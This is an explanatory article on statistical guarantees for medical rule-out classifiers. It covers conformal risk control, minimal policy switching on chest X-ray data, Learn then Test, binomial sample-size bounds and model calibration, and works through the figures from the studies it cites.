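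The next patient's outcome is unknown, so the method counts that patient as a violation, which is the worst case. If the total fits the budget, at most a fraction ε of the n + 1 patients are violations. Under exchangeability, the new patient is equally likely to be any one of the n + 1, so the new patient's chance of being a violation is also at most ε.

The extra violation makes little difference when the sample is large. For independent patients and scores without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss is at most 2/(n + 1) below the budget. With n = 999 cases and a 2% budget, the expected loss is between 1.8% and 2%.

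### Why more caution must never cause a violation

The proof also requires the loss to be monotone in the threshold, meaning that a more cautious threshold never increases any patient's loss. Misses meet this condition because lowering the cut-off score can't turn a detection into a miss.

The condition matters because developers choose their threshold without knowing the new patient's outcome. If they knew it, they could choose a threshold that kept the average loss over all n + 1 patients within budget. Since they assume the worst about the new patient, the threshold they actually choose is at least as cautious. If extra caution never hurts, the chosen threshold's expected loss is no higher than the other's, and the budget holds. Monotonicity also simplifies the search because, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains, developers can start at the least cautious threshold and stop at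 the first one that passes.

The condition fails if an unnecessary test counts as a violation, because lowering the cut-off then prevents some violations and causes others. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct examples where the condition fails and the expected loss is arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the budget.

One repair is to replace each patient's loss at a given threshold with the largest loss that patient would have at that threshold or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with a second repair, which averages the losses over patients before taking the maximum over the same thresholds. Neither repair helps if needless tests count as losses and the most cautious setting is to test everyone. The first then counts a needless test for every healthy patient at every threshold, and the second gives the same total for the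 whole sample.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) takes a more promising approach, splitting the original proof into two parts. The first shows that monotone losses make the chosen threshold stable, meaning roughly that adding or removing one patient hardly affects the result. The second shows that stability makes the budget hold. Developers can therefore use a non-monotone loss if they can show stability some other way.

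### Changing an existing policy as little as possible

Joshi and colleagues take this approach for a hospital that already has a decision policy and doesn't want to replace it, perhaps because staff know it or a regulator has approved it. Their method leaves the policy's advice alone for most patients. For the rest it substitutes a fallback action, the action taken when the first choice is too risky. If π₀ is the existing policy and π the new one, the aim is to

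maximise P(π(X) = π₀(X)) subject to P(ℓ(π(X), Y) ≥ c) ≤ ε.

Here X is what the hospital knows about the patient, Y is the true condition, ℓ is the loss, and c is the cutoff at which a loss counts as a violation. In words, the new policy should agree with the old one as often as possible while violations stay within budget.

The score that decides which patients to switch is the reduction in risk from switching:

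score = (chance of a violation under the existing policy) − (lowest chance of a violation under any action).

If sending a patient home has a 12% chance of ending in a violation and a further test has a 1% chance, the patient's score is the difference, 0.11. Each switch adds one disagreement with the old policy, so it makes sense to switch the highest-scoring patients first and stop when the budget is met. Joshi and colleagues prove that this is optimal when the true probabilities are known.

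In practice a model has to estimate the probabilities, and its errors could push violations over the budget. The algorithm therefore uses labelled cases to set the threshold. It scores every case in the threshold-setting sample and treats each score as a possible threshold, along with the options of switching everyone and switching no one. For each threshold it counts the violations the combined policy would cause, adds one and divides by n + 1. It then picks the highest threshold that stays within the budget, which is the one that switches the fewest cases. If no threshold passes, it gives everyone the fallback action and reports that none passed.

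The strength of the guarantee depends on the fallback action. If the fallback can never cause a violation, whatever the patient's condition, switching to it can only remove violations. The loss is then monotone again, so the expected violation rate is at most ε under exchangeability alone. A poor model leads to more switches than necessary, but the expected violation rate stays within the budget.

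If the fallback can cause violations, the guarantee is weaker and needs more assumptions. Patients must be independent draws from one population, the existing policy must be over budget, the fallback policy alone must be under budget, and switching must on average help the patients whom the model expects it to help. Joshi and colleagues then show that leaving out one case moves the threshold by only about log n places in the ranking of scores, on average. From this they derive, for large enough samples, an expected violation rate of at most

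ε + C × log(n + 1)/(n + 1).

The allowed excess over the budget shrinks almost as fast as 1/n, but its size depends on the constant C. The paper's formula for C never gives a value below 48. With 200 cases, even that value allows an excess of more than 100 percentage points, which guarantees nothing, and getting the allowed excess down to one percentage point would take over 50,000 cases. Constants in such proofs are often far larger than they need to be, and the paper's simulation suggests that this one is. With 200 threshold-setting cases, a budget of 18% and no perfectly safe fallback, the average violation rate was about 18.6%. So the method may work well without a safe fallback, but the evidence for that is experimental.

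### What the cutoff counts as a violation

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the COVID-19 Radiography Database, a public collection of chest X-rays labelled as normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity (a cloudy area on the image). The policy chooses among four actions, and each combination of action and condition has a loss from 0 to 10:

| Action | Normal | Pneumonia | COVID-19 | Lung opacity |
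|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Antibiotics | 8 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Quarantine | 8 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Additional Testing | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

At a cutoff of c = 7, it is a violation to take no action when the patient has any of the three diseases, to quarantine a healthy person or give them antibiotics, or to treat COVID-19 as pneumonia or pneumonia as COVID-19. Additional testing never has a loss above 6, so it is never a violation and is always a safe fallback.

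At a cutoff of 6 or below, testing a healthy person is also a violation, so even testing everyone would cause violations, and no action is safe for all patients. At a cutoff of 3, testing someone with pneumonia is a violation too, and at 2 so is testing someone with COVID-19. A budget for missed disease alone needs a cutoff above 8 and no higher than 9. The X-ray results cover cutoffs of 7, 4, 3 and 2, so none of them is for missed disease alone.

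Changing the cutoff can reverse the advice for a patient. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of being healthy and a 10% chance of having COVID-19. At c = 7, no action has a 10% chance of a violation and testing has none, so the fallback is to test. At c = 4, testing has a 90% chance of a violation because the patient is probably healthy, so the fallback is no action. If a hospital picked the lower cutoff because it sounded stricter, its software would cancel tests to stay within the risk budget.

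The losses have a weak basis. Joshi and colleagues calculated them by subtracting from 10 the utilities that Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) had used on the same images in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*. Kiyani and colleagues designed those utilities with ChatGPT as a proof of concept, and they write that real use would need a more comprehensive approach that reflects everyone's interests.

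The losses also give surprisingly little weight to missed cases. For a patient who is either healthy or has COVID-19, testing has a lower expected loss than no action only if the chance of COVID-19 is above 43%. One missed case is then only as bad as 1.3 needless tests, whereas the 2% test threshold that Kline and colleagues used for acute coronary syndrome implies a ratio of 49. The safety of the fallback is also sensitive to small changes in the losses. If the loss for testing a healthy person were 7 instead of 6, testing would no longer be safe at c = 7.

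### Results on the chest X-rays

The existing policy in this experiment is risk-averse calibration, introduced by Kiyani and colleagues, where "calibration" means setting a threshold. For each X-ray, it makes a prediction set, a list of diagnoses that contains the right one with probability at least 1 − α. It then chooses the action with the smallest worst-case loss over that list. If the list consists of "normal" and "COVID-19", the worst-case losses are 10 for no action, 8 for antibiotics, 8 for quarantine and 6 for testing, so the policy chooses testing.

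Risk-averse calibration guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, the outcome is no worse than the worst case on the list. In their own experiment, Kiyani and colleagues compared it with choosing the action with the highest expected utility. The expected-utility rule took no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. Risk-averse calibration with α = 2% reduced that to under 10%, and average utility fell by less than 5%. The utilities' high penalty for testing healthy people probably accounts for some of the 60%. The guarantee covers all patients together, and Kiyani and colleagues leave separate guarantees for each diagnosis to future work.

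Joshi and colleagues used 70% of the images to train the model, 10% to set up the existing policy, 10% to choose the switching threshold and 10% for the final test. They repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds and averaged the results.

At c = 7, the existing policy with α = 5% had a violation rate of 4%, so the algorithm changed nothing when the budget was 5%. With a budget of 2%, it sent another 6% of cases for testing and the violation rate fell to 2%, or roughly three extra tests for each violation avoided. The average loss rose from 0.53 to 0.63, so the extra tests did slightly more harm than good by the experiment's own measure. That can happen with any cap, because a cap doesn't limit losses below the cutoff. Testing everyone would have raised the average loss to 3.42.

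Setting α to 2% would have been a simpler way to meet the 2% budget, because it needs no switching. A test never has a loss above 6, so risk-averse calibration always finds an action whose worst listed loss is below 7. Violations at c = 7 therefore happen only when the true diagnosis is missing from the list, and setting α to 2% limits these cases to 2%. But this more cautious policy had an average loss of 0.79, compared with 0.63 for the switching method, so targeted switching seems to have been the better way to meet the budget, even for a hospital that was free to change its policy.

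For lower cutoffs, where no fallback is perfectly safe, Joshi and colleagues used a policy with α = 1% and a budget of 10%. They compared their method with switching patients at random until the estimated violation rate met the budget:

| Cutoff c | Violation rate before | Violation rate after | Patients switched by score | Patients switched at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 10% | 9% | 22% |
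| 3 | 19% | 10% | 11% | 22% |
| 2 | 24% | 10% | 16% | 19% |

The scores clearly help, especially at the higher cutoffs, but the word "violation" can be misleading here. At c = 4, the existing policy had a violation rate of 18% with α = 1%, but only 11% with the less cautious α = 2%. The more cautious setting produces longer lists of possible diagnoses, which presumably leads to more tests of healthy people, and each of those tests counts against the policy. Many of the switches in the table are probably cancelled tests.

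### When a needless test counts as much as a miss

Joshi and colleagues' two-action version is the closest of these experiments to an ordinary rule-out. It labels each X-ray only as normal or non-normal and counts any wrong advice as a violation. With a budget of 10%, the switching method met the limit and sent 43% of people for testing, compared with 44% for random switching.

The published averages allow an estimate of how many sick people the policy missed, which these figures don't show. The number of abnormal images equals the number sent for testing, plus the misses, minus the needless tests. The existing policy tested 39% of images and was wrong about 13%, so at most 52% were abnormal. The fallback policy tested 50% and was wrong about 6%, so at least 44% were abnormal.

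The true share of abnormal images is probably near the top of that range. In the four-action version, testing everyone had an average loss of 3.42, with a loss of 6 for each healthy person. If only 44% of images were abnormal, the healthy ones would account for 3.36 of the 3.42. At most 3% of the images could then show pneumonia or COVID-19, which is hard to believe for a COVID-19 database. If 52% were abnormal, those two diseases would make up between 18% and 27% of the images.

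Taking 52% as the abnormal share gives these results, all of them arithmetic from the rounded published figures:

| Policy | Sent for testing | Total error | Misses, share of everyone | Misses, share of the sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing policy | 39% | 13% | 13% | 25% |
| After switching | 43% | 10% | 9–10% | 18% |
| Fallback for everyone | 50% | 6% | 4% | 8% |

A policy that meets a 10% budget therefore sends home about 18% of the people with an abnormal X-ray. Even if only 44% of the images were abnormal, it would send home one in eight people with an abnormal X-ray. This is consistent with the theory, because the budget was for total error, which was 10%. But someone who read "risk controlled at 10%" as a statement about missed disease would badly underestimate how much disease the policy misses.

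Almost all of the existing policy's errors appear to be misses, which is odd for a policy designed to avoid risk. The equal losses may be the cause. When the list of possible diagnoses includes both normal and non-normal, either action could be wrong, and both errors carry the same loss. The two actions then tie, and whether the policy recommends testing depends on how the software breaks ties.

In the last row, giving everyone the fallback action would test 7 more people in every 100 and miss fewer than half as many sick people. The algorithm is designed to stay close to the existing policy, so it stops switching when it reaches 10%. That is sensible only if the hospital has a good reason to keep the existing policy.

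A hospital can avoid the problem by using only sick patients in the threshold-setting sample and counting only misses as violations. Testing then never counts as a violation, so it is a safe fallback, and the exact guarantee applies to the miss rate. The number of needless tests needs a separate check because the budget does not limit it.

### Limiting other errors

*Risk stratification through class-conditional conformal estimation* (Garcia, Sarin and colleagues, 2024) sets separate cut-offs for the two kinds of error. One is meant to limit the share of ill people whom the score rules out, and the other the share of healthy people whom it flags as high risk. The paper applies this method to predicting major cardiac events within 30 days in patients whom ambulance crews assess before hospital, and reports better rule-out performance than the HEART score. In *Performance of the HEART Score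 in pre-hospital settings*, ambulance staff used the HEART score on 331 patients and put 26% in the low-risk group, but 4.7% of that group were having a heart attack.

Across several data sets, the limit on false positives held 96% of the time, but the limit on misses held only 77% of the time. The method may have partly failed, if the data sets differed from the samples used to set the cut-offs, but a valid guarantee on the average rate can also produce similar figures by chance. In the example with 199 ill patients and one allowed miss, the expected miss rate is 1%, yet the classifier would miss two or more of the next 100 ill patients about a quarter of the time. A hospital that expects every audit to come in under the limit needs a lower budget or a stronger guarantee.

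Conformal triage limits the false-omission rate, which is the number of misses divided by the number of people ruled out. The basic four steps can't do this, because a more cautious threshold reduces both numbers and their ratio can rise. Conformal triage sorts patients into low-risk, high-risk and uncertain groups. It chooses the boundaries so that confidence limits on the error rates in the low-risk and high-risk groups stay within budget, and leaves the uncertain group to clinicians.

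Its developers tested it on software that looks for bleeding and other serious abnormalities in head CT scans. They required at least 95% of the low-risk group to be free of abnormalities and at least 90% of the high-risk group to have one. A single cut-off that met the same 95% target produced 233 false positives. Their method produced 8 and put 14% of scans in the uncertain group. False positives made up 45% of the scans flagged as positive with the single cut-off and 5% with their method, so the number of flagged scans must have fallen from about 520 to about 160, which accounts for much of the improvement.

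On a second set of scans, which a senior neuroradiologist had labelled more carefully, the low-risk group fell short of its target. The developers attributed this to the sample used to set the threshold, which was labelled from routine radiology reports and included fewer abnormal scans. The two sets were not exchangeable, so the guarantee didn't apply.

Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes StratCP, which also separates the patients a model is sure about from the rest. It selects patients for immediate action while limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of those patients for whom the prediction is wrong. The remaining patients are deferred, and each gets a list of possible diagnoses. Among deferred patients, the list contains the right diagnosis at a chosen rate, such as 95%. Deferred patients tend to be the difficult ones, so StratCP sets the cut-off for these lists using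 only labelled cases that it would also have deferred.

In a test with 39 eye conditions and a 5% budget, StratCP selected 119 patients on average, with a false discovery rate of 4.8%. Standard conformal prediction selected 98, with a rate of 4.0%. For a gene mutation in brain tumours, the false discovery rate was 4.6% with StratCP and 9.6% with the standard method, almost twice the budget. Zitnik Lab also used StratCP to select brain-tumour patients likely to survive at least 18 months. The prediction was right for 95.4% of the patients it selected, compared with 77.7% of those selected by a simple threshold on the model's top prediction.

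If the action is to send a patient home without a test, the false discovery rate equals the false-omission rate and has the same weakness when disease is rare.

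## Checking how firm the guarantee is

Conformal risk control limits the miss rate only on average over the samples that developers might have drawn. Suppose 100 hospitals each collect 199 ill patients and set the cut-off at the second-lowest score, so that it misses one of the 199. Their miss rates among future patients should average (1 + 1)/200, or 1%. But the true rates will differ between hospitals because their samples differ by chance. We should expect about 41 hospitals to have a rate above 1%, and about five to have a rate above 2.4%.

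A health service that runs all 100 hospitals may care mostly about the total number of misses, which the average describes well. A single hospital has only one threshold, and low miss rates at other hospitals don't help its patients. It needs to know how high the miss rate of its own threshold could plausibly be.

### An upper limit for one threshold

A high-probability guarantee has the form

P(true miss rate of the chosen threshold > ε) ≤ δ,

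where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong, usually 5%. Developers can get such a limit from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of misses in a sample. If the true miss rate were 1%, a sample of 199 ill patients would have a 41% chance of containing at most one miss. At 2% the chance would be 9%, and at 2.4% it would be just under 5%. One miss in 199 is therefore hard to reconcile with a rate above 2.4%, which is the exact one-sided 95% upper bound. The same data support both figures: 1% is the rate to expect on average, and 2.4% is a limit the hospital can be fairly sure of.

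Even a perfect result in this sample would leave an upper bound of 1.5%, so 199 ill patients can never show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. With no misses, the requirement is (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which works out at roughly 3/ε ill patients. Each miss raises the number:

| Misses in the sample | Ill patients needed to show a rate below 1% | All patients, 10% prevalence | All patients, 0.5% prevalence |
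|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 3,000 | about 60,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,700 | about 95,000 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 | about 126,000 |

Kenya's national tuberculosis survey, with its 298 confirmed cases, would fall one case short of the first row.

These are the smallest samples that can show the limit is met, and a good classifier may fail with them unless it is nearly perfect. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the 1% limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 ill patients without a miss. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating a rate below 1%, its developers would need about 1,900 ill patients.

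Published studies often fall far below these numbers, even when the total number of patients looks large. Kyung, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *On-Device ECG and Vital-Sign Prediction of 24-Hour Mortality and Unplanned ICU Admission*, evaluated a smartphone system that reads photographs of heart tracings and vital-sign monitors. They used 2,000 randomly chosen emergency visits to a South Korean hospital, but only 26 of them involved acute coronary syndrome. The system detected 24 of the 26, a miss rate of 7.7%, with a 95% interval that reaches 25.1%. (That interval is two-sided. The one-sided bound, which is comparable with the 2.4% above, is about 22%.)

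The false-omission rate in the same data is 2 out of 1,976, or 0.1%, which would satisfy almost any limit that surveyed doctors have named. Kyung and colleagues nevertheless write that their results do not validate the system for rule-out. Detecting all 26 cases wouldn't have validated it either, because the one-sided upper bound on the miss rate would still have been 11%. The hospital had 45,078 adult emergency visits that year, which at the same rate would have included nearly 600 cases. A larger sample was therefore probably feasible, though cardiologists would have had to confirm many more diagnoses.

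A tight bound can also mislead, because a binomial bound accounts for sampling error but not for flaws in the data. The system flagged all 378 patients who went to intensive care unexpectedly within 24 hours, which puts the one-sided upper bound on its miss rate at 0.8%. But the records don't show whether staff took the measurements before or after the patients deteriorated, so the system may have been flagging people who were already critically ill.

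### Testing many thresholds at once

The calculation so far assumes that developers choose a threshold, or the number of misses they will allow, before looking at the sample. In practice they usually compare many thresholds and keep the one that spares the most people a test. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (Sesia and Svetnik, 2025) explains why ordinary confidence intervals then fail. Each interval is valid for a threshold fixed in advance, but the least restrictive threshold that appears to meet the risk budget may do so only by luck. Confidence bands that cover every threshold at once solve this, though they are often so wide that the rule clears few patients.

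*Learn then Test* (2021) introduced a method that is usually less wasteful. It treats each threshold as a hypothesis to test:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the labels in the threshold-setting sample.
2. For each one, suppose that its true error rate is above the budget.
3. Calculate the p-value, the chance of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly at the budget.
4. Reject the supposition where the p-value is small enough, after a correction for the number of thresholds.
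5. Use whichever of the surviving thresholds sends the fewest people for testing.

The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of candidates. Another, fixed-sequence testing, puts the candidates in order beforehand, tests each at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. Suppose developers have 473 ill patients, a 1% budget and four candidate cut-offs:

| Test anyone scoring at least | Misses out of 473 | p-value | Passes fixed-sequence test (5%) | Passes Bonferroni (1.25%) |
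|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.9% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.03 | 1 | 4.98% | Yes | No |
| 0.05 | 3 | 30% | No | No |
| 0.10 | 8 | 95% | No | No |

Fixed-sequence testing starts at 0.02 and allows a cut-off of 0.03, while Bonferroni allows only 0.02. For misses, the natural order is from the most cautious cut-off to the least, and adding candidates then doesn't make each test stricter. Conformal risk control would have accepted a cut-off of 0.05, because (3 + 1)/474 is 0.84%, but the firmer guarantee from fixed-sequence testing requires the lower cut-off of 0.03.

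Learn then Test examines each threshold separately, so it doesn't need errors to fall steadily as the threshold becomes more cautious. It therefore works for the false-omission rate and for budgets that count needless tests. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that the limit also holds for a model of any quality, as it does with conformal risk control.

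With a poor model or a small sample, the rule clears hardly anyone. *ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, 2026) used the method outside medicine, to decide which multiple-choice questions a language model could answer without first reasoning at length. With a 5% limit on errors among the quick answers, the largest of three related models could answer 24.5% of the questions that way. One of the smaller models could answer 6.5% and the other none, which in a clinic would mean testing everybody.

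Ding and colleagues also counted all questions generated from one template as a single sample. Several visits by one patient, or several recordings of one person's cough, need to be counted as one sample too. Kyung and colleagues could not tell how many of their 2,000 visits were repeat visits by the same people, so they warn that their intervals may be too narrow.

Sesia and Svetnik used simulations and American health records to compare high-probability control with control on average for choosing cancer patients at low risk of an adverse event. Control on average typically let them select more patients, but high-probability control gave stronger guarantees, especially when a rule selected few patients. They also proved that the two targets differ only when selection is rare. So for a classifier that rules out a third of its patients, the choice between them matters mainly when the sample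 used to set the threshold is small.

### Testing errors and referrals together

A classifier that sends every patient for further testing misses no cases, so it can pass any test of its miss rate without being useful. In *Safe to Stop?*, Wu and Rus (2026) prevent this by testing the error rate together with the share of patients the system handles on its own.

Wu and Rus's system diagnoses emergency patients with abdominal pain. A language model reads the patient's history, proposes one of nine diagnoses and suggests the next test. A separate stopping rule then accepts the diagnosis, carries on to the suggested test or defers to a clinician. They wanted 95% confidence both that at most 25% of the diagnoses the system made on its own were wrong and that it handled at least 70% of patients without deferring.

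Each requirement gets its own p-value. The first is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were 25%, and the second is the chance of handling so many patients if the true share were 70%. The rule passes only if the larger of the two is small enough. A hospital could test a rule-out classifier the same way, with a limit on the miss rate and a minimum share of people ruled out.

The data came from 1,834 past emergency visits, one per patient. Wu and Rus used 1,100 to build the system, 367 for the statistical tests and 367 for a final evaluation. One of their rules, a mixture, picks one of three simpler stopping rules at random for each patient, with probabilities chosen to keep the cost of testing low. In the test sample, it handled 280 of the 367 patients and got 51 wrong (18%), with a p-value of 0.4% for each requirement. In the evaluation sample, it handled 78% of patients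 and got 16% of those wrong. When the language model decided for itself when to stop, and never deferred, it got 31% wrong and ordered more than twice as many medical tests.

Those p-values don't amount to a guarantee. Wu and Rus had already seen the test and evaluation labels while developing the method, so they call the results exploratory and say that a new, untouched group of patients is needed. The correction for multiple thresholds covers only the candidate thresholds on the list. It cannot account for every earlier choice made after seeing the labels.

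They also repeated the design on 20 different splits of the data. A simpler rule, with one threshold and no random mixing, passed in 15 of them, while the mixture passed in only six. In five splits no mixture met the design targets, and in the other nine a mixture met them but failed the test. These failures probably occurred because the mixture's probabilities are set to minimize cost within the design targets, which leaves little margin if the next sample is less favourable. Using only one favourable split would have hidden how often the mixture fails, and developers of rule-out classifiers could easily run the same check.

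Another result casts doubt on the assumption that further testing is always the safe choice. When Wu and Rus made the language model order every available test, its error rate rose from 28.3% on the history alone to 34.3% after all twelve tests. The rate was 27.5% after one test and 35.7% after eight. The same 367 patients appear at every stage, so the full workup led to 22 more wrong diagnoses than the history alone.

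Wu and Rus attribute the pattern to this model and this data set, so it doesn't mean that tests harm diagnosis in general. Between 62% and 79% of the requested tests had no result in the records, so the model mostly received notes that nothing was available. But if the same software interprets the extra tests, a hospital can't assume that the fallback action is safe. It also has to measure the error rate after those tests.

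### Whom the guarantee covers

All these limits, however firm, are averages over some group of people. A limit on the miss rate covers all ill patients, but someone the classifier has just advised to go home also belongs to the group of people who received that advice, which the limit doesn't cover separately. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that applies the limit separately to the people who receive each action. It builds on risk-averse calibration, which produces lists of possible diagnoses that include the right one for, say, 95% of all patients. The new method guarantees 95% among the people advised no action, 95% among those sent for testing, and so on.

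Protecting the people advised each action is difficult because the advice depends on each patient's list of possible diagnoses. If the developers lengthen the lists to protect people advised no action, some of those people will be advised to take a different action, which changes the group that needs protecting. Zhu and colleagues deal with this by giving each action its own threshold and setting all the thresholds together. For each diagnosis a new patient might have, the algorithm adds the patient to the labelled cases as if that diagnosis were correct and recalculates the thresholds. The final list contains the diagnoses that still qualify under the recalculated thresholds.

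The experiment uses the same COVID-19 X-rays, actions and utilities as Kiyani and colleagues. Under those utilities, the policy advises no action only when "normal" is the only diagnosis on the list. For people advised no action, the list is therefore wrong exactly when they are ill, and the new guarantee limits the false-omission rate to 5%. The older guarantee is much weaker for them. If 5% of all patients may have a wrong list and 31% are advised no action, up to 16% of those advised no action could be ill.

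| | 5% limit over all patients | 5% limit for each action |
|---|---|---|
| Advised no action | 30.9% | 4.9% |
| Sent for additional testing | 68.4% | 91.3% |
| Critical errors, share of all patients | 4.0% | 0.35% |
| Average number of diagnoses listed, out of four | 3.25 | 3.37 |

Critical errors, which are decisions with a highly adverse outcome, fell by more than 90%. Avoiding each one took about six extra tests. If most of the critical errors were misses, someone who considers a miss as bad as 49 needless tests would accept that tradeoff.

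List length is a poor measure of caution here. Zhu and colleagues argue that the method is not overly cautious because the lists grew by only 3.7%, but the share of people whom the policy cleared fell by more than four-fifths. A classifier is of little use to a programme that sends 91% of people for further testing.

Like that of conformal risk control, the guarantee holds on average over the samples used to set thresholds, so it does not give 95% confidence in the particular thresholds a hospital uses. In a check on one rare action, the list contained the right diagnosis about 93% of the time, below the guaranteed 95% but above the older method's 87%.

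A hospital that wants a firm limit on the false-omission rate, the share of people sent home who have the disease, can use the binomial test on a new sample of people the classifier has ruled out. If 299 such people all turn out to be healthy, the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. In the running example, the classifier rules out 36% of patients, so finding 299 takes about 830 patients. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000. However, the limit on the false-omission rate is a weaker claim, and someone has to find out what happened to people who had no further test.

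Developers can check limits for subgroups such as age bands or ethnic groups by repeating the same test within each group, but this takes more data. Showing a miss rate below 1% in each of four groups takes at least 299 ill patients per group, or 1,196 in total. At 10% prevalence, that means about 12,000 patients if the groups are equally common, and more if one of them is small. Wu and Rus did not claim that their limits held for each of the nine diagnoses in their study, because their rule failed for some of them even though it met its limits overall.

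Subdividing patients into groups, however small, does not guarantee an error rate for one person. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica Hullman lists the belief that the guarantee applies to individuals as the first of four common misunderstandings. She cites a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that presents conformal prediction as a source of personalised uncertainty. The software uses the patient's own data to produce its list, but the error rate still describes a population. A guarantee for every possible patient requires assumptions about how risk varies between patients, because the sample may contain nobody who closely resembles a particular patient.

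A reader who works with insurance claims described the practical consequence in a comment on Hullman's post. A health service might order biopsies for everyone with a risk above 1% to find most cases of a disease, but that does not make an invasive test worthwhile for each of those people.

### The critics' case

Hullman also points out that some medical papers present the score behind a conformal method as a measure of how strange a new patient is, as though it could detect a change in the patient population. The score only measures how badly a proposed diagnosis fits the model's prediction, so a model that is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar kind of patient can produce a reassuring score. Some versions tolerate certain kinds of distribution shift, but users have to specify which kinds, and Hullman stresses that no method tolerates shift without additional assumptions.

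Some critics reject conformal prediction for medicine because its guarantee is only an average over all patients. Finally, she objects that they judge a whole family of methods by its simplest member. Versions with separate guarantees for each diagnosis or group already exist.

Mehrtens and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, accept that such versions exist but raise objections that are harder to dismiss. They write that conformal prediction may have little practical value when there are only a few possible diagnoses. With two, the list can contain "healthy", "ill" or both, which a pair of cut-offs could also provide. The X-ray experiment supports this objection even with four diagnoses, because its lists included more than three of them on average and so gave a doctor almost no information. For a rule-out, however, the hospital uses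 a cut-off with a stated error rate rather than the list, and that cut-off is as useful with two diagnoses as with twenty.

They also advise against using conformal prediction for selective classification, in which a model classifies only the cases where its confidence is high and passes on the rest. A rule-out works in much the same way, and the objection is sound for the standard method. A 95% guarantee over all patients does not carry over to the patients with only one diagnosis on their list, as Zitnik Lab found in its brain-tumour test. Wu and Rus address this by testing the error rate within the selected group, while Zhu and colleagues build the selection into the guarantee.

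The most practical objection to separate limits for groups or diagnoses is that they need more labelled cases, which may not exist. Mehrtens and colleagues ask whether those cases would do more good in training a better classifier. For a rare disease with a few dozen known cases, training may well be the better use. But anyone who wants to show that a classifier misses fewer than 1% of ill people needs at least 299 ill patients. That number comes from the binomial distribution, so it applies whether or not a conformal method set the threshold. Developers who use all their cases for training may get a better classifier, but they will have no way to show how many ill people it misses.

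## Testing the model and its data

The guarantees described so far hold only for patients like those in the threshold-setting sample, and a hospital that adopts someone else's classifier can't assume its own patients are similar. It has to check the predicted risks against its own patients' outcomes and count how many cases the developers' threshold misses. It also needs to know whether the model detects the disease itself or only something that accompanied it in the training data.

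### When a predicted 1% means 3%

People usually judge a model by how well it ranks patients, measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show that all of them are too low. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, which estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but doctors following them would advise even women at extremely high risk against the more extensive operation.

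Much smaller errors can also send the wrong people home. Suppose a model puts 10,000 patients into four groups in the right order, but each predicted risk is a third of the true one:

| Predicted risk | True risk | Patients | Ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3,000 | 9 |
| 1% | 3% | 2,000 | 60 |
| 3% | 9% | 3,000 | 270 |
| 11% | 33% | 2,000 | 660 |

The AUROC is 0.83, the same as it would be if the predicted risks were correct. A hospital with a test threshold of 2% should rule out only the first group, which would miss 9 people. If it trusts the predictions, it also rules out the second group and misses 69, raising the miss rate from 0.9% to 6.9%.

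The false-omission rate averaged over both groups is only 1.4%, which hides the mistake. Ruling out the second group avoids 1,940 needless tests and misses 60 cases, or about 32 needless tests avoided per missed case. A 2% threshold requires at least 49, so by its own standard the hospital should have tested this group.

Predictions that are too high lead to needless action. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk in 2 million British patients. The AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk, so at a 20% threshold it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

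### Four levels of calibration

*A calibration hierarchy for risk models*, by Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, defines four increasingly strict levels of calibration: mean, weak, moderate and strong.

Mean calibration requires the average predicted risk to equal the share of patients who are ill. The usual check is to divide the number of ill patients by the sum of the predicted risks. In the table above, this ratio is 999/333, or 3, so even this simple check is enough to reveal the problem. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 new patients, the ratio was 1.23, meaning that 23% more of them had cancer than the model predicted.

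The average prediction can be right even when the low predictions are badly wrong. If the same model had predicted 9% for the third group and 35.3% for the fourth, its predictions would add up to 999 cases and the ratio would be 1, but a predicted 1% would still correspond to an actual rate of 3%.

Weak calibration also requires the predictions to have the right spread. To check it, statisticians fit the line

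log-odds of disease = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk,

where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The number b is the calibration slope and should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, so they are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients. That is the dangerous direction for a rule-out. Suppose the slope is 0.66 and a prediction of 20% is correct. A predicted 60% then means 45%, which makes no difference to a rule-out because those patients go for tests anyway. But a predicted 1% means 2.9%. Overfitting, in which a model picks up chance patterns in its training data, tends to produce slopes below 1, so the lowest predictions of a new model deserve the most suspicion.

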